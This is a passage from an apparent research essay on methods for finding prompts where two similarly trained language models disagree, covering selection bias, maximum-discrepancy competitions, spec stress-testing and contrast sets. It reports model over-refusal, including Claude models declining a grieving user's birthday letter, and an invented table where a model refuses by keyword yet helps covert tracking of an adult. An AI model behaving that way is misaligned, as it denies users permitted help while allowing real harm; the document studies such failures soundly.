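Benchmarks have the same problem in a milder form. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly split the tasks of 14 language-model benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The leading model's two scores differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. A correction that estimates the bias by resampling the tasks cut this difference to 0.7 points. One of the benchmarks scores 173 models on 500 tasks. A search for divergence picks the highest-scoring prompts from hundreds of thousands and averages over perhaps ten responses for each, so the bias should be much larger.

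The simplest remedy is to discard the responses used for selection and sample both models again on the chosen prompts. The new scores will be lower on average, and they are the ones to report. Raters should also see only the new responses. Even if both models write the reference nine times in ten, a search through many similar prompts will find some on which one model happened to refuse repeatedly. Raters who saw those refusals would be judging behaviour that users rarely meet.

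Dropping the prompts whose fresh scores are low applies a second cut-off, which brings the bias back. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, when a candidate's true value is one standard error below the cut-off but it passes anyway, its score overstates that value by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Researchers who filter twice therefore need a third batch of responses for the final measurement.

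Sampling new responses to the selected prompts removes the effect of random variation in sampling, but not in training. The null pair should therefore go through the same search, with the same number of prompts selected and new responses sampled for them.

### Maximum discrepancy competition

Choosing test cases on which two models disagree is older than large language models. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, used it to compare mathematical models of how people perceive images. A computer altered an image to make one model's score as high as possible, and again to make it as low as possible, while keeping the other model's score constant. If people could easily tell which of the two resulting images looked better, the model that scored them equally had to be wrong. Wang and Simoncelli pointed out that this did not prove the other model right. When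 they compared two measures of image quality this way, five viewers found more obvious failures in mean squared error than in the newer structural similarity index.

The words of a prompt can't be adjusted in small steps the way the pixels of an image can, but searching a pool of existing examples avoids this problem. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) searched a pool of 168,000 photographs to compare eleven image classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they selected the 30 photographs whose two predicted labels were furthest apart in meaning, and asked people whether each label was correct. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the selected photographs. Both were right on 32.9%, often because a picture contained two objects, and both were wrong on 13.6%.

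Two of their choices could also be useful for language models. Under their distance, confusing two breeds of dog was a smaller error than confusing a dog with a watermelon. A divergence score could similarly place partial help halfway between refusal and full help. The distance for the job reference would then fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. But if one model always refused while the other refused half the time and gave partial help the other half, the distance would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

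Wang and colleagues also kept only photographs on which both classifiers were at least 80% confident. The equivalent for language models would be to require the same code in at least eight of ten responses from each model. This would remove a lot of noise, but also the job reference and any other prompt where one kind of training had left a model undecided.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, adapted the method to compare language models. Every model answers every prompt in the pool $\mathcal X$. For each pair of models $f_i$ and $f_j$, a program then selects prompts one at a time, where the $k$-th selection is

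$$\hat x^{(k)}=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal X\setminus\mathcal I}\; M\big(f_i(x),f_j(x)\big)+\lambda\,M(x,\mathcal I).$$

$M$ measures how similar two texts are, so the first term is low when the two models give very different answers. The second term penalises a prompt for resembling those in $\mathcal I$, the set of prompts already chosen for that pair of models, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. When Feng and colleagues left out the penalty, four of the ten prompts selected for one comparison of writing asked for poems in a particular form, compared with only one when they included it.

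After the program selects $K$ prompts for each pair of models, people read the two answers to each prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie. The votes are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Since $K$ is fixed, enlarging the pool takes more computation but no more human work.

The experiment compared eight now-obsolete models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro, in four scenarios: scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding. Language models generated 30,000 prompts for each scenario from existing benchmark questions. Feng and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In each scenario, they selected 10 prompts for each of the 28 pairs of models, for a total of 280 comparisons. Thirteen postgraduates judged the answers.

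To test whether the selection helped, they compared it with random sampling for seven of the models on reasoning. Ratings spanned 355 points with selected prompts (802 to 1157) but only 81 with random prompts (947 to 1028). Under the Elo formula, a model with a 355-point lead is expected to win 89% of comparisons, and one with an 81-point lead 61%. The ranking from selected prompts also matched the models' ranking by accuracy on GSM8K, the school-mathematics benchmark from which the prompts were derived, except that the bottom two models were swapped. With random prompts, OpenChat-3.5 ranked fifth, although it was second on GSM8K.

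This is good evidence that researchers learn more from each human judgement when the prompts are selected. But part of the wider spread comes from the selection itself, which tends to leave out problems that both models solve in the same way. So the 355 points don't measure how far apart the models would be on ordinary problems.

The experiment also tested ability rather than values. School mathematics problems have right answers, so when two solutions reach different answers, at least one is wrong, and a competent rater can tell which. The seven models' accuracies on the benchmark ranged from 11% to 93%, whereas the models in a matched pair should be about equally capable. The results therefore don't show that the method would find differences in norms between two similar models, or that raters would agree about those differences.

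Individual cases also call for caution because, in the algorithm that Feng and colleagues describe, each model answers a prompt only once and the raters judge those same answers. The models wrote them at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the answers fairly random. With 30,000 prompts to choose from, some were probably selected because one model gave an answer that it would rarely repeat. The ranking may still hold, since the errors could affect all the models, but a researcher who wants to explain a particular disagreement would first need to check that it recurs.

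### Comparing reward models in the same way

Researchers can also look for disagreement one stage earlier, in the reward models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, have two reward models $A$ and $B$ score the same two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to a prompt $q$. They select the cases with the largest values of

$$\Big|\big[s'_A(q,a_1)-s'_A(q,a_2)\big]-\big[s'_B(q,a_1)-s'_B(q,a_2)\big]\Big|.$$

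Each bracket is how much higher one reward model scores $a_1$ than the other response. The formula is the reward-level divergence defined earlier for a matched pair, except that Luo and colleagues first rescale each model's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

One study tested ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, each with five responses from a varied group of language models. It selected the ten largest disagreements within each of the 45 pairs of reward models, for a total of 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better. On a sample of 200 cases, it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

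The reward models agreed with the judge on between 24.9% and 91.6% of the cases that involved them. These figures are not accuracies, because in each case two reward models prefer opposite responses and the judge picks one, so exactly one of the models is right. The average over all ten should therefore be about 50%, however good or bad they are as a group, and it is 49.9%. A reward model that agrees with the judge on 25% of these cases might still be right about nearly every ordinary pair of responses. Wang and colleagues likewise warned that the method compares their image classifiers with one another and doesn't measure absolute performance.

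The ranking also differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last but had done much better on the benchmark. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well reward models handle unfamiliar cases.

That could be right, but the rescaling might also explain some of the change. A single extreme score stretches a model's range, so rescaling squeezes its other scores together and makes its leads look small. When the search pairs such a model with another, it will mostly select cases where the other model has a strong preference, and strong preferences are more likely to be correct. Stable rankings don't rule out this bias, because it could be just as stable. The rankings hardly changed over five runs with different prompts and responses, while random selection gave much less stable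 results. A matched pair needs rescaling less, because both reward models learn from the same kind of comparison and express their leads on the same log-odds scale.

The formula can also give a large value when both reward models prefer the same response. In the earlier example with label shares of 75% and 95%, the reward gap is 1.85 even though the two policies behaved alike. The gap is only 0.61 with shares of 45% and 60%, where they behaved in opposite ways. A search that used the reward gap alone would score the harmless case three times as high as the important one. Luo and colleagues count a win only when the two reward models disagree about which response is better, but they don't apply this condition when selecting cases. For a matched pair, it would make sense to require it from the start.

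### What each score misses

Embedding distance is the easiest score to use because it needs only the text of the responses. Its main fault is that any difference in content raises the score, whether or not the difference is important. Most of the writing prompts that Feng and colleagues selected were open-ended requests, and two short stories can have different plots without expressing different values.

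Embedding distance can also miss a difference that takes up only a small part of a response. Suppose two models give a landlord nearly the same page of advice on ending a tenancy, but one adds a sentence about how to avoid giving proper notice. The embeddings may be almost identical. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation between tone and substance. When their answers were challenged, the 14 models tested apologised in 33% of their replies, but 59% of those apologies left the original claim unchanged. An embedding might put two apologies close together even though only one model had changed its position.

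The choice of similarity measure also affects how well the selected prompts separate the models. In Feng and colleagues' writing scenario, the models' ratings spanned 301 points with OpenAI's embeddings, 182 when GPT-4 judged similarity, and 115 with an older measure called BERTScore. The models ranked in nearly the same order with all three.

The reward gap can detect preferences too weak to change what a policy writes. Researchers need the reward models to compute it, which rules out most commercial systems and any model trained by DPO. The gap also depends on which responses are scored. If no candidate reply to the request for a reference suggests asking the former employer for a neutral letter, the gap can't show that one reward model would favour this. It also misses differences that first appear during the policy's training, a real possibility given what Buyl and colleagues found.

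Coded action comes closest to the aim of disagreement mining because it ignores wording and records what the user would get. But it misses differences between responses that receive the same code. Suppose someone asks how to divide their parents' estate among three siblings. One model suggests equal shares, and the other suggests giving more to the sister who gave up work to care for the parents. Both responses are coded as full help, so the divergence score is zero, even though the models disagree about what fairness requires.

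More detailed codes would catch some of these cases, but they are harder to apply consistently. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, two experts judged whether a model had maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its claim. They agreed on 69% of replies, with a kappa of 0.54 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Merging the four categories into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", raised kappa to 0.67. Scoring responses from 0 to 6 on a named value also adds detail, but someone has to name the value beforehand.

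The best approach is probably to use coded action for the main search, then search again among the prompts where the two models' codes match. In the second search, a language model could summarize in one sentence what each response recommends, and the program could measure embedding distance between the summaries instead of the full responses. This should find the dispute over the estate while ignoring most differences in tone and length. The summaries would add errors, so the selected prompts would still need fresh responses.

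Researchers should also send raters some prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. Only these prompts can reveal a kind of disagreement that every score misses, and researchers will need them later to estimate how often the models differ in ordinary use.

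## Generating prompts that make two models diverge

A search can only return prompts that are already in the pool. Suppose the two models disagree about a kind of request that comes up once in a million conversations. A pool of 300,000 prompts has about a 26% chance of containing at least one example, and a single example would not be enough to reveal a pattern.

Capable models agree on most common requests, so a pool of them yields few disagreements. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) showed 100 people pairs of sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to come across. They then tested how well nine language models, the newest from the time of GPT-2, predicted the answers. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly agreed, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.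 On pairs selected because two models disagreed, many differences in accuracy appeared. The accuracies spread out even more when the researchers replaced words in natural sentences to push the models apart, and the three weakest models fell far below 50%. The researchers point out that searching a corpus covers only a small part of the space of possible sentence pairs.

### The generation loop

A researcher can have a third language model, the generator, write prompts beyond those in the pool. The researcher can start by giving it two values that may conflict, such as honesty and compassion, and asking for a request that an assistant can't answer without giving up some of one or the other. Suppose it proposes a request from a hospice nurse who wants help with a letter to a patient's widow. Both models being compared write a kind one, so the divergence score is close to zero.

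The generator then receives the responses and the score, and revises the prompt. In the new version, the widow has asked whether her husband was in pain at the end. He was, and the nurse wants the letter to say that he wasn't. The human-feedback model now includes the false reassurance in nine of ten responses, and the AI-feedback model in two of ten. The total variation distance is 0.7, which is high enough to keep the prompt.

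Each prompt then goes through two checks. A person or another language model judges whether a nurse might really ask it, and a program compares its embedding with those of the prompts already kept and discards near-duplicates. Without the second check, a generator that found one productive theme might write the same letter two hundred times, each for a different relative.

The selected prompts need fresh responses, as they do after a pool search. The null pair needs its own loop, with the same number of proposals and revisions. Scoring the null pair on prompts written for the matched pair would understate how much divergence the loop can produce from noise, because the generator never adapted those prompts to the null pair.

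The generator can also start from observed differences instead of abstract values. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that runs two models on 1,000 real user prompts and has a language model list how each pair of responses differs. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis about how the models behave. A generator could write prompts to test these hypotheses. This would keep the search closer to ordinary use but would miss disagreements that don't show up at all in responses to ordinary prompts.

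### Stress-testing model specifications

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated a large number of prompts and then filtered the results, rather than revising each prompt based on its score. They were looking for flaws in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

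They started from 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude models, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each of 150,000 random pairs, they asked a language model to write a user question that forces a trade-off between the two values. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the questions, because the three models differ in style and in the topics they tend to choose.

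Many of the first questions were too neutral to make the models diverge, so the generators wrote two more versions of each, one in which the user strongly favors the first value and one in which the user favors the second. In one request in the dataset, the user wants a paragraph with no caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. After the researchers removed refusals and unfinished attempts, over 410,000 scenarios remained.

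Twelve models answered the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Asking a language model to rate the answers directly tends to give unreliable numbers, so the scoring had two stages. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote seven strategies for answering the question, from one that opposes the value as far as possible (0) to one that favours it as far as possible (6). A language model then matched each response to the closest strategy. If $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement on scenario $x$ is

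$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\operatorname{SD}\big(r_1^{v},\dots,r_{12}^{v}\big),$$

the larger of the two standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. Six models at 1 and six at 4 would just reach it. A lone dissenter would reach it only by scoring 0 where all the others scored 6, or the reverse. For a matched pair, the standard deviation is simply half the gap between the two scores, so the same threshold would require a gap of three points.

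A program removed near-duplicates by repeatedly picking the scenario with the highest product of disagreement score and embedding distance from those already chosen. Among similar scenarios, this favours the one on which the models disagree most. This left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement across all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among the five from OpenAI. Closely related models also diverged often, with 10,160 scenarios separating GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.1 mini and 9,245 separating Claude 4 Opus from Claude 4 Sonnet. A loop aimed at a matched pair would therefore probably find enough candidates, though some of these differences may be due to chance or to differences in ability.

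### When the rule is at fault

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether disagreement points to problems in OpenAI's published spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the spec and judged whether each response from the five OpenAI models was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. In the table, a response counts as flagged if most judges did not find it compliant.

| Responses from the five OpenAI models | Random generated scenarios | High disagreement, all twelve models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
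|---|---|---|---|
| None flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some flagged | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Joint failure was 4.6 times as frequent in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed as in random scenarios. Each sample had 1,000 scenarios, so the 1.1% rate in the random sample represents only about eleven cases, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9. Among the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed, joint failure rose from 0.7% at the low end of disagreement to 9.7% at the high end.

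Zhang and colleagues argue that when models respond differently and all of them violate the spec, this suggests a flaw in the spec. If five models try different approaches and a compliant answer exists, at least one of them should usually find it. In some of the cases they read, no such answer seemed to exist. Under OpenAI's spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also withhold dangerous information, so both helping and refusing break a rule when a request might come from a legitimate researcher. In other cases the spec lacked guidance. All five models refused to explain how to build a firearm from household items, but only some of them suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges found every response compliant.

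Two models can diverge because a rule is unclear, rather than because either model is faulty. If the human and AI labellers for a matched pair worked from the same written principles, and the models diverge where those principles conflict, rewriting the principles may help more than changing who applies them.

The multiples somewhat overstate the link between disagreement and unclear rules. In 77% of the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models, the judges flagged some responses and passed others, which looks more like a fault in particular models than an unclear rule. Sensitive topics could also make every model fail more often, even under a clear rule. Because a verdict of "ambiguous" counts as a flag, an unclear rule also tends to produce joint failure partly by definition.

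The judges were not very reliable either. Any two of them agreed on 68–77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several judges, was only moderate at 0.42. If a flag from any one judge had been enough, the rate of joint failure at the high end of disagreement would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. Zhang and colleagues see the judges' disagreements as further evidence that the spec is unclear, and their examples support this. For instance, the judges split over a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request, because one considered the omission a factual failing and another didn't.

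No panel of people judged the cases, and a panel might have disagreed with the researchers. For example, three Claude models declined when a user asked for a birthday letter in the voice of their late father, using his favourite sayings. Zhang and colleagues cite this as possible over-caution. Bereaved people might agree, or they might think the models had good reason to decline. The twelve models also differ in far more than their labels, so these disagreements can't show what AI feedback does.

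### Controversial stimuli

Research on vision offers a clearer precedent for generating test cases and then asking people to judge them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, wanted to know which image classifiers recognise objects most like people do. Classifiers that score well on ordinary test images must mostly agree about those images, so the researchers synthesised new ones. To make classifier $A$ see a 7 and classifier $B$ see a 3, a program started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to increase

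$$\min\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that $A$ assigns to a 7 being in the image. The minimum is high only if both classifiers are confident and they contradict each other. Applied to language models, a score of this kind would favour consistent behaviour without a fixed cut-off. For the nurse's letter, it would be the smaller of 0.9 (how often the human-feedback model includes the reassurance) and 0.8 (how often the AI-feedback model leaves it out).

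In the first experiment, 30 people looked at 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely it was that each digit was present in each image, and could rate several digits highly, or none. Of the nine classifiers, a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like instead of only learning to tell digits apart, best predicted their ratings. On the ordinary digits alone, however, it did worse than several of the others. No classifier predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did. A second experiment used small photographs of objects and 60 people, half of whom saw a new batch of synthetic images. The results from the two halves were virtually identical, which suggests that they didn't depend on a few particular images. Researchers could check a generation loop in the same way by running it twice from different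 starting points.

A study of faces comes closer to the matched-pair problem, because its networks shared one architecture and differed only in their training. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained six networks on different tasks and datasets, then tested which one judged the similarity of faces most like people do. Participants placed six pairs of faces at a time along a line from "identical" to "maximally different". Three groups of 30 people each saw a different set of computer-generated faces. With random faces, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others. The same was true of faces spaced evenly from very similar to very different, even though people's judgements of these were highly consistent. With faces optimised to separate the networks, a network trained to recover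 a face generator's settings from its images predicted people's judgements better than the other five, and it did so again with a second optimised set.

The optimisation also dealt with chance differences in training. For each network, the researchers trained another copy from different initial weights. They then looked for faces on which a network's judgements were easy to predict from its copy but hard to predict from any other network. For a matched pair, the equivalent would be to train two models on each kind of label, with different seeds, and have the loop maximise

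$$d(\mathrm{AI}_1,\mathrm{H}_1)-\tfrac12\big[d(\mathrm{AI}_1,\mathrm{AI}_2)+d(\mathrm{H}_1,\mathrm{H}_2)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distance between two models' responses. A prompt then scores well only if models with the same label source agree with each other. The generator might still exploit quirks of those four models, so the final test should use models with seeds it has never seen, much as the researchers used held-out copies in their simulations.

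Two classifiers that contradict each other can't both be right, but two different replies to the nurse could both be acceptable.

### Whether generated prompts are too contrived

A loop that rewards disagreement might end up writing requests that nobody would ever make, and users have little reason to care if two models disagree only about gibberish. Early experiments give some support to this worry. When Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte generated images to make two ordinary classifiers disagree, many of the images looked like noise to people. Golan and colleagues also found that people systematically preferred natural sentences to altered versions, even when the strongest models rated the altered version at least as likely.

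The newer work on images suggests fixing this by restricting what the search can produce. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched among images a pretrained generator can make, instead of altering pixels freely. They made 1,008 images that pairs drawn from four strong classifiers categorized differently, and 60 people chose between the two categories. The images didn't always look natural, but a person's choice matched the majority of the other participants 85–87% of the time. Each classifier matched people about half the time, but as with the paired reward models, the average has to be 50% because each choice agrees with exactly one of the pair. Better evidence comes from 17 other classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They matched people 67% of the time on average, while participants matched each other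 81% of the time.

The nearest equivalent for prompts is to have a language model write whole requests instead of swapping individual words. Copying the rest of the image method would require too many samples. The image search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or as many as 11,000 images for one result. Testing that many prompts, with ten responses from each of two language models, would take 220,000 responses to find a single prompt. A text loop therefore has to rely on a few well-chosen revisions.

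Unusual requests can still be worth studying. A generated prompt can show that the models apply different norms somewhere, though not how often users meet the difference. A contrived case may also isolate a disagreement that other details obscure in real conversations. The finding matters more if it extends to realistic requests, which researchers can test by comparing the models on similar real prompts from the pool. If the models also differ, even slightly, on ordinary requests for tactful letters, the nurse's case looks like an extreme example of a real pattern.

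Researchers can also ask people how plausible the prompts are. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five raters judged each of 100 machine-written scenarios, all from a collection that had already passed human review. Overall realism averaged 4.10 out of 5, but that average includes qualities such as clarity and importance. The scenarios scored lower, at 3.86, on how likely they were to occur in real use, partly because some were deliberate attacks. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators rated 160 generated scenarios for realism, correct risk labels and suitable tools, and their pass-or-fail verdicts matched on 91.9%. Agreement could be that high simply because both annotators passed nearly every scenario.

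Absolute ratings are hard to interpret because it isn't obvious what a real prompt would score, but comparing generated prompts with real ones avoids this problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares synthetic test transcripts with real deployment transcripts and measures how often the synthetic one seems more realistic. One comparison pairs transcripts of the same task, so an unusual task doesn't count against the synthetic version. Another compares each of 50 synthetic transcripts with all 50 real ones, so the choice of task also affects the result. A researcher could likewise show people the nurse's request beside a real request for a difficult letter. If they pick the generated one as more realistic about half the time, its wording probably doesn't make it seem artificial, though the situation might still be rare.

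Automatic filters are cheaper, and they can catch faults other than implausibility. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) uses two judge models to reject scenarios that contain implausible details, repeat an earlier scenario, or steer the assistant towards particular advice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) keeps a generated dilemma only if the two sides genuinely conflict and the wording doesn't favour either. The second requirement would exclude many of the slanted requests that Zhang and colleagues produced on purpose. Both kinds of prompt are useful. A balanced prompt shows which value a model prioritises, while a slanted one also shows how readily the model defers to a user who has already decided. Reporting the two separately would keep a difference in deference from being mistaken for a difference in values.

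### When the generator resembles the AI labeller

The choice of generator also determines which disagreements researchers find. In the face study, the winning network had been trained on output from the same face generator that produced the test images, and Golan and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured it. Disagreement mining risks a similar problem if the generator and the AI labeller come from the same model family, for example if one Claude model labelled the training data and another writes the prompts.

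Models tend to perform better on tests they wrote. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's accuracy relative to the average of a reference group. This relative accuracy was higher on the model's own test than on a human-written one, by about 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. Most of the gap (67% and 80%, respectively) came from wrong answer keys, since a model that makes a mistake when writing the key often repeats it when taking the test. The rest came from the choice of subject matter and the style of wording.

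This is fairly good news for disagreement mining, where people rather than the generator decide which responses are acceptable. The advantage is at risk if models from the generator's family also do the judging. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation into English, mostly from languages with little training data. On average, Claude Opus 4 ranked 0.09 places higher on its own texts than on its rivals' when an independent metric scored the translations, and 0.55 places higher when each model scored the translations of its own texts. For GPT-4.1, the figure rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. A coding model or plausibility filter also acts as a judge, so it should come from a different family than the generator. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* used only GPT models to write and validate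 its dilemmas, so its checks could all miss a blind spot common to that family.

Both studies measured performance on tasks with better and worse answers, and it isn't known how far the bias extends to norms. There are two reasons to expect some bias there. First, the generator may describe dilemmas in terms that resemble the labeller's reasoning. Those terms would be familiar to the AI-feedback model, which learned from that labeller, while the human-feedback model would have to extrapolate. Second, the generator may omit the situations that the labeller overlooks, which are the ones where people would be most likely to fault the AI-feedback model. Both effects would make AI feedback look better than it is. Refusals can also leave gaps in the prompts. High-risk biological and chemical scenarios were underrepresented in the dataset from Zhang and colleagues because safety measures had blocked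 many of the requests to write them.

The most direct precaution is to use several generators from outside the labeller's family and have people write some of the prompts. Yuan and colleagues also had their generators pool ideas for topics and paraphrase one another's questions, which makes a question's style a weaker clue to which generator wrote it. They then gave more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined test. With this and a step for correcting answer keys, the average correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But the weighting seems unsuitable for disagreement mining, because it would give less weight to a generator that found a real disagreement the others missed.

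It is better to record which generator wrote each prompt and compare the verdicts across generators. Suppose people favour the AI-feedback model on 60% of prompts written by generators from the labeller's own model family and on 45% of prompts from other generators. The choice of generator would then affect the conclusion, and a pooled figure would hide this. The comparison is fair only if every generator covers the same topics. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* found the same behavioural patterns whether a Claude or a GPT model had written the scenarios, which is reassuring, but the two models covered different subject areas. Giving both the same pairs of values would have separated the effect of the writer from the effect of the subject.

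## Contrast sets and the search for general patterns

A single prompt on which the models disagree doesn't show which of its details caused the disagreement. Suppose a father asks how to see his 15-year-old daughter's location on his phone. She has agreed to it, and she walks home from band practice after dark. The human-feedback model explains the settings, and the AI-feedback model refuses. The cause might be the daughter's age, the idea of tracking someone, or just the phrase "15-year-old". A contrast set, like the one for the mother with dementia, can separate these possibilities.

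### Where contrast sets come from

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) developed contrast sets to expose models that passed tests by using shortcuts. In one dataset, models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in examples where the answer was yes, so a model could score well by treating them as a sign that the answer was no. The test examples had the same pattern as the training examples, so the test couldn't reveal the shortcut.

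Let $x$ be a test example and $d$ a measure of distance between inputs. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\varepsilon\},$$

which contains every nearby input $x'$ together with its correct label $y'$. A contrast set is any sample from this set, usually chosen so that the correct label changes. A model has contrast consistency on a set if it labels every member correctly. Gardner and colleagues used no formula for $d$. They relied on experts to make edits that were small but changed the answer. For example, a caption about two dogs facing each other becomes false if "two" becomes "three" or "dogs" becomes "cats".

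Researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its original authors, wrote the edits. Gardner and colleagues advised against using crowd workers, who might not understand what the dataset was meant to test. They also kept models out of the process, because a writer who sees a model's answers tends to write edits aimed at that model's mistakes. Most edits took one to three minutes.

The models tested, many of them built on BERT and similar systems, are long obsolete, but their drops in performance on contrast sets explain why the idea caught on.

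| Task | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| What does a prepositional phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

In the last row's example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser rarely got both versions right, which suggests that it used the same attachment for a given group of words regardless of what followed. An ordinary test would mark it correct whenever that attachment happened to be right.

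The edited examples don't seem to have been much harder for people. On four datasets, members of the team answered examples that colleagues had edited. Their scores fell by only 0.4 points on film reviews, but by 6.8 points on one reading task. Gardner and colleagues also point out that the method can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place but can't confirm that it is in the right one, because a model that passes might still fail on edits that nobody wrote.

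### Changing one moral fact at a time

In disagreement mining, a contrast set starts with a prompt that the search selected, and the edits change facts that could affect what a good response is. In this invented example, twenty people said whether an assistant should help with each version of the father's request, and each model answered each version ten times.

| Version of the request | What changed | People in favour of helping | Human-feedback model helps | AI-feedback model helps |
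|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "15-year-old" daughter who has agreed | Original | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| B. Daughter "in tenth grade" | Wording only | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| C. Daughter is 25 | Age | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| D. As C, but she walks home from teaching 15-year-olds | Irrelevant mention of minors | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| E. As C, but she doesn't know about the tracking | Consent | 1 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
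| F. As A, but she doesn't know about the tracking | Consent | 11 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| G. As A, but he wants to know if she is seeing her boyfriend | Purpose | 9 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| H. As A, but a court has ordered him to keep away from her | Severity of harm | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The human-feedback model changes its response where people change their verdict. The AI-feedback model refuses whenever the phrase "15-year-old" appears and helps otherwise. It helps with B, where the daughter is the same age as in the original, and refuses D, where no child is being tracked. Its worst failure is E, where it helps a man track an adult without her knowledge. It is right to refuse H, but the other rows suggest that the court order was not the reason it refused.

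Without the contrast set, a researcher might have concluded from the original prompt that the AI-feedback model was more protective of children's privacy, mistaking a crude reaction to a phrase for a difference in values.

At least 18 of the 20 people agree on six of the eight versions. The human-feedback model usually gives the response they favour on each of those six, but the AI-feedback model does so on three, so only the human-feedback model has contrast consistency. The measure becomes stricter with every version added, so it should be used only to compare models on the same sets.

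F and G have no agreed label. Some people think that parents may secretly check where a 15-year-old is, and others think that this betrays her trust. With 11 people in favour and 9 against, a different twenty could easily have produced the opposite majority. Contrast consistency requires a correct answer, so it should be calculated without these versions. Researchers should set the level of agreement they require before they see the models' responses, because otherwise they could drop whichever versions weaken their result.

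The disputed versions are still informative, because a change in the facts can clearly affect people's judgement even when they are split on the right answer. When the daughter no longer knows about the tracking, support for helping falls from 19 to 11. The human-feedback model's rate of helping falls from ten in ten to four in ten, but the AI-feedback model's stays at one in ten. This shows that consent made no difference to the AI-feedback model's response, whoever is right about F. Removing disputed versions would also leave mostly easy cases, where two sets of norms are least likely to conflict.

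Changing exactly one fact is hard. A daughter of 25 has more right to decide who tracks her, but she is also more likely to live elsewhere and less likely to be in a school band. If a model's response changes, any of these could be the reason. If two or three people each write their own version of every edit, a stray detail is less likely to explain the result. Rewordings such as B also help, because they show how much a response changes when the facts stay the same.

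The winner's curse can also distort a contrast set. If a researcher compared new responses to the edited prompts with the responses that led to the original prompt's selection, the disagreement would seem to shrink after almost any edit, and each changed fact would look like the cause. The original prompt therefore needs new responses too.

### Proposing a general statement

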